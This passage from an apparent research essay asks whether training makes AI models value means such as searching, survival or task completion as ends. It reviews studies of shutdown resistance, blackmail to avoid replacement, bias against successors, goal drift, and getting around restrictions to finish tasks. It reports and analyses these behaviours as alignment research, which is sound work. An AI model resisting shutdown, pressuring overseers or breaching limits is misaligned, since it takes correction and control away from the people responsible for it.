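Here "right" and "wrong" are the amounts invested in stocks that suit the main goal and stocks that don't. An agent that inherits low-emission stocks and invests all new money for profit can still score 0.8 if the inherited stocks make up 80% of its holdings. This is roughly what happened after the 32-quarter switch, when most models identified the new goal and invested new money correctly but did not sell what they already held. In one run, Qwen3-235B called two low-emission stocks prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no explicit instruction to sell.

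Uncertainty about the instructions may explain part of this. In the runs where models took over under pressure, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made explicit that the whole budget included money already invested. Other models improved slightly or not at all. How well a model followed its main instructions when given conflicting orders didn't predict how well it resisted drift.

A preference for environmental goals could also contribute, since the models in the original study drifted further when the pressure was towards low emissions. But Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote their instructions to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, which a preference for environmental goals can't explain. The thinking version usually noticed the change, and the GPT and Gemini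 models switched reliably.

How much drift a model inherits also depends on the task. The same team built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while receiving messages that urged it to put the sickest first. When newer models continued from GPT-4o mini's record in this task, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a goal switch.

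### Displacement in context and change by training

None of these experiments changed the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model's next action depends on those weights and the text in its context. After 32 quarters of buying one kind of stock, the context contains a short instruction to stop and a long record of purchases, and the record can outweigh the instruction. When it does, the means has replaced the end in that conversation. Terminalization is a change that training makes in the model, so it should also appear in new conversations.

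In a test that bears on this difference, Arike and colleagues cleared the conversation at the end of the first phase but left the instructions and portfolio unchanged. Longer first phases then stopped producing significantly more drift. If pursuing profit had given the agent a lasting new final goal, the effect should have survived clearing the conversation.

The takeovers also suggest that the drift did not come from an instrumental goal becoming terminal. A newer model that inherited GPT-4o mini's drift had never pursued the temporary goal itself, so it had no instrumental goal that could have become terminal. It had only a record of another agent's choices. Drift could also weaken when a model restated its task. Arike and colleagues describe runs in which asking an agent for its goal led it to notice that it still held the wrong stocks. GPT-4o, for example, then recommended selling them.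 An agent that had adopted profit as an end would have had no reason to correct itself.

Displacement in context can still be serious, because agents increasingly work for long periods and hand tasks to one another. It could outlast a conversation if an agent saves notes and reads them later. Training could also build the drift into the model if developers rewarded successful tasks whose transcripts contained it. The goals in the trading studies all came from prompts, and Arike and colleagues leave goals acquired in training to future work.

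Researchers could test this by training a model on many tasks in which raising money first always helps it reach the assigned goal. They would then start a new conversation, tell the model that money is of no further use, and let it choose between raising more and finishing the task. They would also give this choice to a copy of the model saved before the training, to check whether any preference for money came from that training.

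## Searching and checking after the answer is known

Gathering information is a more plausible candidate for terminalization than getting a key in a text maze, because developers train language models on tasks where gathering information helps. A model that answers questions with a search engine is rewarded for correct answers, and searching often helps it find them. Several recent studies tracked such models during training and counted the searches and checks that came too late to help.

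### Searches that add nothing

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a model to answer questions with a search engine and rewarded only the final answer. Early in training, the model answered some questions without searching, but by step 50 it searched on nearly every question. The share of its searches that came after it had found sufficient evidence kept rising and eventually approached 50%.

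They also trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, an outcome-based method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On seven sets of test questions, all three models searched on every question they could have answered from memory. Between 13% and 16% of their searches were redundant, here meaning that the model's own answer to the search query already agreed with the documents it retrieved. This rate isn't comparable to the 50%, which measures how often the model had already found enough information, not how often it knew the fact beforehand.

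Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave Qwen2.5 models a Python interpreter instead of a search engine. After initial training on example solutions, they trained the models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per competition problem. To estimate a reasonable upper limit, they sampled each model many times on each problem before reinforcement learning, took the highest number of calls among its correct attempts, and averaged these numbers across problems. The trained models consistently exceeded this limit. But the limit comes from the weaker models that existed before reinforcement learning, and a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls.

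Models also make some excess tool calls without this kind of training. On school-level problems that models usually solved without tools, Zeng and colleagues found that four models trained for tool use averaged 1.42 calls per problem, while six general-purpose open models averaged 0.86. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Describing a tool in the prompt may be enough to lead a model to use it, and Tang and colleagues told the model in their prompt that it could search as many times as it wanted.

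### Checking an answer again

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their chain of reasoning and then check it several times. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks this behaviour as Qwen3-4B-Base is trained using GRPO, with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. As accuracy rose, the model repeated its answer more often and, once the answer had appeared, used more words associated with checking. It also used more of these words before the answer appeared, so training may have encouraged checking in general.

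*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such checks achieve. The study ran eight finished reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and treated everything after the first candidate answer as re-checking. This re-checking took up 17% to 48% of the text. More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

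Four of these eight models learned to reason by imitating other models' transcripts. They may have copied the checking without it ever being useful to them, in which case terminalization in the strict sense can't explain it.

The amount of late checking depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models produced 41–52% of their reasoning after the earliest step at which their trial answer matched their final one. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that models seldom continued for long after first giving a correct answer, although self-checking filled much of their reasoning.

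All of these measures rely on hindsight. The result of a check is unknown until the model runs it, so a check that only confirms the answer may still have been worth making.

### When it pays to stop

A rational agent stops searching when the expected gain from another search falls below its cost. Zeng and colleagues write the condition for using a tool as

ΔP > (λ / R) × ΔC

where ΔP is the increase in the probability of a correct answer, R is the reward for a correct answer, ΔC is the extra cost of using the tool, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost.

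In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1, the first search is free, and each further search costs 0.03.

| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the last search | Expected reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | – | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.080 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 0.005 | 0.815 |

The agent should make one more search after the first and then stop. If searches cost nothing, it should make all four and continue for as long as there is any gain at all. Once the gain reaches zero, it has no reason to search again but no reason to stop either. (Looking only one search ahead works here because each search helps less than the one before. On a question that needs two linked facts, the first search may be worthless until a second one completes it.)

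The gains from real searches flatten in a similar way. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches per question. Its accuracy improved most with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while the computation used per correct response kept rising.

A model in outcome-based training usually loses no reward for extra searches, unlike the key-collecting agent, which lost a little with every wasted step. Together, the re-checks that Kang and colleagues counted raised accuracy, and training did not penalize them. By the stopping rule they were therefore worth making, and they are excessive only for someone who has to pay for the computation.

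The simplest alternative to terminalization is therefore that tool calls carry no penalty, which requires no change in what the model pursues. This doesn't explain every case, though. Zeng and colleagues tested ReTool-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to use tools. On easy problems, it made about three calls per problem when it had tools, yet it was right 91.8% of the time with them and 98.1% without them. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because the researchers classified problems as easy by the model's success without tools. But if the calls did lower its accuracy, even an agent that faced no penalty for them should have stopped making them.

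Searching can also do harm when a question has no answer. When Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini more searches, it correctly declined to answer fewer unanswerable questions. Training mostly on answerable questions would do little to teach a model when to give up.

### What happens when training charges for searches

If models search too much because searching isn't penalized, a penalty should reduce the excess. Both teams tried a penalty of 0.05. Zeng and colleagues continued training models that had already learned to overuse tools, and applied the penalty to every tool call in a correct solution.

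Tang and colleagues penalized the model only for searches that a question didn't seem to need. The model attempted each question four times with the search engine and four times without it. If at least two of the attempts without it succeeded, every search counted as unnecessary. If none did, the researchers penalized only searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. They applied the penalty only after the model had learned to search well, and only when its answer was fully correct.

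The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without the charge.

| Questions | Searches or calls, without → with charge | Accuracy, without → with charge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.26 → 0.56 | 73.9% → 74.0% | Tang and colleagues |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 3.02 → 0.96 | 57.6% → 53.6% | Tang and colleagues |
| All seven question sets | 2.94 → 0.97 | 50.2% → 48.7% | Tang and colleagues |
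| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.2 → 0.3 | 92.3% → 92.4% | Zeng and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.5 → 2.3 | 40.0% → 35.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.6 → 2.5 | 23.3% → 24.2% | Zeng and colleagues |

On the easier questions, the penalty removed most of the calls without reducing accuracy, so those calls had been close to useless. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by four points, which suggests that some of the removed searches had helped. The fall on AIME 2024 was little more than one problem in 30, so it may be due to chance. The comparison by Tang and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because their method gave the model practice at answering from memory.

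When Tang and colleagues penalized all searches equally, the model stopped making searches it needed, and its training collapsed at around step 250. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes another selective method, which discourages tool use mainly where the model can succeed without tools. The method reduced tool use by 20% on average compared with GRPO and improved task performance by about 10%.

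A quick fall confirms that the model could do its task with fewer searches, and it is what the zero-cost explanation predicts. But the speed of the fall says little about how strongly the model was inclined to search, as the arithmetic of GRPO shows. The method gives each attempt an advantage

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose that four attempts all reach the correct answer, with one, two, three and four searches. Without a charge they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages the extra searches. With a charge of c for each search after the first, the rewards are 1, 1 − c, 1 − 2c and 1 − 3c, and the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The charge cancels out, so in a group like this a tiny charge pushes against the fourth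 search as hard as a large one does.

As with retraining the shield collector, that push would weaken both an acquired end and a behaviour that had merely gone unpenalized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a quick fall in searching is 0.95 if searching had merely gone unpenalized and 0.85 if information had become an end. If these are the only explanations and the prior probability of terminalization is 20%, seeing the fall lowers that probability only to about 18%.

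Instructions reduce excess tool calls without changing the model's weights, so they are a better test than retraining of whether the model values information for its own sake. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls at every level of difficulty, including on hard tasks where the models needed them. A model that strongly valued information for its own sake shouldn't cut its calls so readily. The drop on hard tasks also suggests that models are bad at telling which calls they need.

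### Doubting an answer that is already right

A model may keep searching because it underestimates how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer is worth 1, the model's answer has a 98% chance of being right, and a check would raise this to 98.3%. If the model estimates that the check would raise its chances from 85% to 95%, it should accept a penalty of 0.03 for checking. Poor self-knowledge can therefore explain why a model seeks useless information even when searching is penalized, while the lack of a penalty can explain only unpenalized searches.

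Zeng and colleagues looked for this kind of misjudgement. They measured how reliably each model solved problems without tools, using 1,024 attempts per problem, and then gave it tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time without them. Across models, they found no consistent relation between how reliably a model could solve a problem alone and how often it called tools.

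Zeng and colleagues then trained models to prefer correct solutions that used few calls over solutions to the same problems that used many. ReTool-32B's calls fell by 82.8%, and its accuracy rose by 3%. They take this as support for the misjudgement explanation, but the training directly favoured fewer calls, so it should have reduced them whatever had caused the extra ones.

Kang and colleagues found that models re-checked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats re-checking as a sign of uncertainty, but in that case models should re-check more on hard problems. Habit would fit the finding better, for example if models check whenever they reach an answer and reaching it early leaves more room for checking. Doubt could still be the cause if models misjudge which problems are hard.

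*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models' internal activity carries signals of whether an answer is correct, but that models don't reliably use these signals to stop early. A model might therefore check an answer again even when its internal activity indicates that the answer is right. Its stated confidence might not match whatever controls the checking, which complicates any test that relies on asking the model how confident it is.

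### A verifier with its own standard of certainty

A demand for certainty can also come from the prompt. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system in which a planner divides a question, two searchers gather evidence, a verifier reviews their work and a summarizer writes the answer. In one illustrated run, the verifier repeatedly rejected answers the searchers had already delivered and sent them back for revision. They describe this as a form of goal drift in which the verifier overweights its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt.

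Verification was useful only for answering the question, so the example looks like a means overriding its end. But the verifier's role came from its prompt, and the researchers kept the weights of the models doing the task frozen. A model told to review answers may reject too many because it cannot tell when one is good enough, even if it doesn't value certainty for its own sake. Shen and colleagues also don't report how often this verifier rejected good answers.

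### Paying for information that cannot help

Stronger evidence for terminalization would come from a model that, across unrelated tasks, gives up part of its score for information it has reported cannot change its answer. Researchers could give a model a score to protect, let it answer a question, and ask whether any further document could change that answer. If it answers no, they would offer it a document for a stated deduction of a few points. A model that searched only because searching carried no penalty should decline the offer.

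The model's stated confidence may be unreliable, so the researchers should also lock its answer before offering it the document. Then nothing it reads could improve the answer, even if the model still has doubts. The document should also be useless for later tasks, and it shouldn't reveal how the researchers assign scores, since a model could use that to earn more points.

Habit could still explain the purchases, because a model that has made thousands of searches might accept an offer to search again regardless of the price. To test this, the researchers could offer information in unfamiliar forms, such as a sealed note or a colleague's opinion, and vary the price. If the model stopped buying at roughly the same price in history questions, programming and travel planning, its purchases would be hard to explain as a response to one familiar cue.

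The closest existing experiments are in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), where agents weigh the cost of gathering more information against their uncertainty. The agents balanced cost and performance better when they were given estimates of that uncertainty, which suggests that some unnecessary searching and checking happens because agents don't know how uncertain they are. But the information in those tasks could still improve the agents' decisions, so gathering it doesn't show that they valued it as an end.

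As in the proposed test with money, a copy of the model saved before outcome-based training should receive the same offers.

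## Resistance to shutdown: self-preservation or unfinished work

An agent can't finish a task once it is switched off, so staying in operation is a means to almost every task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the best-known evidence that models act on this. In 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. Some people interpreted this as a survival drive, which would mean that continued operation had become an end in itself for those models.

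A model that cares only about its task has reason to resist shutdown, and so does one that values continuing for its own sake. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes telling the two apart by their internal states, on the hypothesis that a terminal interest in continuing makes those states more tightly linked. The experiments on language models took the simpler approach of changing what the model stood to gain by continuing.

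There is also a reason to doubt that ordinary training would turn survival into an end. The game agent had to fetch its keys and the question-answering models had to make their searches, so training could reinforce both. A language model in training normally keeps running until its task ends, whatever it does. Unless some training tasks include a threat to stop the model, it performs no act of self-preservation that the reward could reinforce. (It may learn related skills, such as saving its work before time runs out.)

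### A shutdown in the middle of a mathematics task

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated reports of models resisting shutdown in 2025, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request mathematics problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that requesting the next one would shut the model down. To obey, the model had to make that request, which would prevent it from ever submitting its answers.

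They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem in its next turn. If it first tried to save its results, submit its answers early or look around, the run counted as a failure, so the failure rate is much higher than the rate of sabotage. Palisade Research, the organisation that first reported the behaviour, counted only successful interference.

The table shows the results, from 1,000 runs per row for Gemini and 500 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

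| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% | – |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% | – |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% | No resistance |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% | No resistance |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | 100% |

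Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to unclear instructions. The user had given the model two conflicting instructions without saying which mattered more. Whenever the warned model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or at least not losing its progress.

The prompt that raised compliance from 84% to 100% also included an instruction to keep requesting problems. In some earlier runs, the model had stopped acting altogether because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown, and these runs counted as failures. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to obey rather than from saying what took precedence.

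In the runs that failed, Gemini also often wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of failures without a warning and 89% of those with one. (Gemini 2.5 Pro itself classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.) The warning reduced failures in which the model did not voice this suspicion from about 623 to 18 per 1,000 runs, but it only halved those in which it did, from about 307 to 142. We can't conclude that the suspicion caused the remaining failures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not report how often the model had it in runs where it complied.

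One reader objected that the warning had been clear enough, since someone who agrees to give up their pen on request before taking a quiz doesn't then hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who finds a key and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game early may well assume that the voice is part of the game.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to terminalization. Once the model has submitted its answers, staying in operation does nothing for the task. A model that valued continued operation for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, and a habit of resisting shutdown notices should also have persisted. All three models complied every time, even though this condition used the original instructions rather than the clarified ones. This is what we would expect if they had resisted only to finish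 their work.

### What the perfect scores rule out

If a model resists with probability p in each run, the probability that it never resists in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a result of zero failures rules out any p for which this probability is below 0.05. For 1,000 runs, that means

p > 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

or a rate above about 0.3%. For 500 runs the limit is about 0.6%. A model that resisted once in every 1,000 runs would still have had a 37% chance of a perfect score in Gemini's test. The limit also applies only to the setting tested, since the runs repeated one situation with one prompt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda think that resistance could well reappear in a modified environment, or in a much larger number of runs.

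A perfect compliance score is strong evidence against a strong survival drive but little evidence against a weak one. In a made-up example, before the test there is a 5% chance that the model values survival strongly as an end, a 15% chance that it values it weakly as an end, and an 80% chance that it values it only as a means. The chance of perfect compliance is 2% for a model with a strong drive, 80% for one with a weak drive, and 90% for one that values survival only as a means. After a perfect score, the probability of a strong drive falls to about 0.1%, but the probability of a weak one falls only to about 14%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda reach a similar conclusion without numbers. Their results don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and they consider this environment too sensitive to wording to measure one.

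Other clarified prompts did not remove the behaviour entirely. Thorstad gives figures from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, who tested 13 models. When they instructed models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Even when they told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it resisted in 2% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and confirmed that Palisade's prompts worked less well than their own.

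They take this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. The fall in Grok 4's resistance from 72% to 2% fits that view, because a drive strong enough to override one clear instruction shouldn't be so easily overcome by a more emphatic one. The remaining 2% could still come from a weak preference for survival, or from runs in which the model suspected a trick. Thorstad adds that resistance after a clear instruction was largely confined to one of the 13 models, and that most of the other results could be evidence against widespread resistance.

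### A goal from the prompt or a goal of its own

The results started a dispute between Nanda and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where they appeared. Nanda distinguishes two reasons why a model might preserve itself. It may notice that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. Or reinforcement learning may have left it with a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. He thinks the first reason is enough to explain everything in the experiment. He doesn't rule out the second, but no longer counts this experiment as evidence for it.

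Habryka thinks the first reason is already the worrying one. Survival helps with almost any goal, so a model that reasons well will work out in each new conversation that surviving is useful. If so, models will resist shutdown in many contexts even without a lasting desire to survive. The clarified prompt gives him little comfort because, although it may stop a model from resisting shutdown, developers can't write a separate instruction against every harmful action that might serve a goal. He also expects such reasoning to grow stronger as models train on longer tasks.

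Nanda argued that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, developers can also use the prompt to set limits, for example by telling the model never to do anything its creators would object to if they fully understood it. A goal that the model carries from one context to the next would be harder to limit this way. Another participant doubted that such general limits would have worked here and predicted that only an instruction specifically about shutdown would have stopped the resistance.

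Habryka and Nanda can both be right because they are asking different questions. Habryka is asking how dangerous a capable model with a goal will be, and his answer holds even if survival is only a means to that goal. Nanda is asking whether training has given the model an interest in surviving that does not depend on its current task, and only this question concerns terminalization. A model that resisted shutdown in every task in order to finish it would confirm Habryka's prediction without having a terminalized goal.

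### Transfer across contexts

Nanda's distinction suggests a way to test whether survival has become an end in itself. If it has, the model should favour survival in new conversations, when it has no unfinished work, and when the threat takes an unfamiliar form. A model that took its goal from the prompt should stop favouring survival once the prompt no longer gives it a reason to.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives an example of such transfer that researchers created deliberately. They trained models on single exchanges in which the model treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In one, the model was asked whether it was alive, and it replied that it was not biologically alive but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios. In each, another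 model questioned the trained one for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

The tendency was strongest after training on answers that gave the model a personal stake in continuing, and weaker after training on a comparison set that removed that stake but still recommended continuation on practical grounds. A transcript that scored 8 contained clear arguments for self-preservation, but no refusal or deception. The researchers trained the preference directly, so this isn't terminalization. However, evaluators can use the model, which is known to have the trait, to check whether a proposed test would detect it.

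Transfer alone doesn't establish terminalization either. A model could have learned from novels and films that artificial minds fear being switched off, and that expectation would carry over to every conversation. Researchers would again need to compare the model with a copy saved before outcome-based training to separate this influence from the effects of that training.

### Acting against replacement without an assigned goal

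Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models, produced the result that is hardest to explain as an attempt to finish work. In its best-known scenario, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

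In one condition, Lynch and colleagues gave the model no explicit goal and removed every conflict between it and the company except the plan to replace it. According to the emails, the new system had exactly the same operational priorities and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the highest blackmail rate among its earlier models was 96%, for Claude Opus 4, but that figure is not for the condition without a goal.

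Lynch and colleagues could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the setup, but they suspected a combination. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities. Some asserted outright that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it.

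Of these, only the desire to survive would be a sign of terminalization, because a model that wrongly believes the company needs it still treats survival as a means. The condition does show that the behaviour can occur without an assigned task, which weakens the explanation that fitted the mathematics experiment well.

thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* cites a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line in the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have tried to preserve itself without that line. If the line was also in the prompt that assigned no goal, the model was still being prompted to think about continuing.

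Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, also criticise the design because the scenario offered harmful action as the only way to preserve the model's goals, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given. Role-playing or instruction-following could also explain the behaviour. They rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the trait. The rating rests on this study and a 2024 experiment in which models acted to protect their existing preferences from retraining. Both used acute, artificial crises.

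### Expectations learned from stories

Anthropic's researchers have since favoured an explanation based on the model's pretraining text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the developers had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it had spread from other parts of training, or whether safety training had not covered the situation. They think the main cause was the gap in safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. They propose that the model, faced with the fictional company, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as its pretraining text suggested an AI in such a story would act.

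Several of their experiments fit this. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that safety training had shaped. They also trained a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none specifically about blackmail, and then on general conversation. It misbehaved less than a model trained without the stories. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

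These results show that changing a model's expectations about AIs changes its behaviour, but the original behaviour may not have come from those expectations. Stories about admirable AIs might suppress a preference even if it came from somewhere else.

Their observations during reinforcement learning are more relevant to terminalization, because misbehaviour in these scenarios should have grown if that training were turning survival into an end. It declined, even in the comparison run without the new stories and documents. This is only moderate evidence against terminalization, because the training may have included tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which could have hidden a growing interest in survival.

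### Arguing against a successor

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested for self-preservation without a crisis or an opportunity for blackmail. Each model was given the test scores of two systems and asked whether the newer one, whose average score was up to five percentage points higher, should replace the older one. The model judged every case twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate to replace it. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 cases in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system but replacing that system when it played the new one.

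Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. GPT-5.2 reached 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. Random answers could produce such reversals in up to 25% of cases, but they would produce equally many in the opposite direction. Migliarini and colleagues describe those as extremely rare, so the models' role changed their judgement.

It is less clear that the models cared about survival. A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned, as a lawyer does, would also get a high score. Migliarini and colleagues did add a neutral judge, and in the models with the highest rates, the deployed system departed from the judge's verdicts more than the candidate did. But the judge had no side to argue for, so a better control would be a model speaking for the vendor of the old or new system, with its own operation not in question. If its recommendations reversed just as often,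 the test would be measuring loyalty to an assigned role.

When the models appeared under their real names, their preferences also fit poorly with valuing survival as an end in itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although either replacement would have ended its operation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any successor, including some with lower scores, so its low rate of refusal may reflect deference more than sound judgement.

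Instructions made a large difference here too. The table shows how often two versions of Qwen3-30B reversed their recommendation.

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

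Migliarini and colleagues see the 32.1% resistance rate that remained after an explicit instruction to accept replacement as a sign of a robust objective that competes with safety guidance. The reasoning version's results suggest otherwise. It had more reinforcement learning than the standard version, so if this training made survival an end, it should have resisted replacement more. It resisted much less, and almost not at all when told to accept. This may be partly because it can recognise a test, since mentioning an evaluation reduced its rate by 13.5 points. Migliarini and colleagues also say their measure captures preferences, not the motives behind them.

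### Whether the results hold for newer models

The blackmail result no longer holds for Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation. A small independent rerun of the scenarios also found no harmful behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.0 Pro still misbehaved more than the other four models in that rerun, and often treated the scenario as a puzzle. Warnings and threats had little effect on the models' behaviour, but a clear ranking of goals worked better the more specific it was.

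A perfect score is less reassuring if the model was trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained this way, and that some of the scenarios gave the model a way to avoid shutdown. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The training may also help explain why Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate of the 23 models. Its score is therefore weak evidence about whether outcome-based training makes survival an end in itself.

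In the independent rerun, Claude usually identified the scenario as an evaluation in its reasoning, which also complicates the results. But telling all the models that they were being evaluated reduced the harm only slightly, so recognizing the test probably doesn't explain the perfect scores on its own.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment with models released after spring 2026. The perfect compliance they found, like the resistance reported earlier, was in models from 2025, and the review by Uuk and colleagues covers only systems available by the middle of that year. A follow-up by Anthropic replaced the original scenarios with a wider range of simulated deployments, in which agents altered records and hid a code change.

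## Completing the task beyond what was asked or allowed

The models that resisted shutdown in the mathematics experiment seem to have done so to finish their work, which raises the question of whether finishing has become an end in itself. For a developer, a finished task is a means of serving the user. If the user no longer needs the result, or if getting it would mean breaking into someone else's computer, the developer wants the model to stop. Outcome-based training rewards finishing the task, usually without checking for either problem.

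Task completion is the most plausible candidate for terminalization in a language model. Ngo and colleagues expect a policy to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Searching helps with some training tasks and writing code helps with others, but completing the task, as the grader judges it, earns the reward in all of them.

For the same reason, terminalization is harder to prove here than anywhere else. If training rewarded completion directly, the model may have pursued it for its own sake from the start, even though the developer wanted it as a means. Terminalization in the strict sense would require that the model first finished tasks because finishing helped the user, and later finished them whether or not it helped.

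### How training can discourage stopping

Outcome-based training with GRPO could produce a model that won't stop when it runs into a restriction. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task that is too hard to solve properly. In three, it runs into a restriction, stops and reports failure. In the fourth, it gets around the restriction and returns an answer that the grader accepts. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the fourth attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to get around the restriction and less likely to stop and report failure honestly.

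If all four attempts had solved the task properly, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about restrictions. When a grader misses breaches, very hard and impossible tasks are therefore the most dangerous to train on. If the grader had detected the breach and scored it −1, the advantages would have changed sign and training would have favoured stopping.

### Three readings and what they predict

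A model that goes beyond what was asked or allowed to finish a task may value completion for its own sake. It may instead be doing whatever it expects a grader to reward. Or it may be treating the instruction to finish as more important than the limits that came with it. These three explanations imply different behavior in four situations.

| Situation | Completion valued for itself | Pursuit of the score | Overzealous instruction-following |
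|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already done | Stops, but may resist having the work undone | Continues if more work might raise the score | Carries out any instruction still left over |
| The user no longer needs the result | Continues | Continues only if someone will still score it | Stops when told plainly |
| The task is impossible | Keeps looking for a real solution | Tries to make failure look like success | Keeps trying, or reports failure if the instructions allow it |
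| The test has a known flaw | Does the real task, even if that lowers the score | Exploits the flaw | Does the real task, unless it takes passing the test as the instruction |

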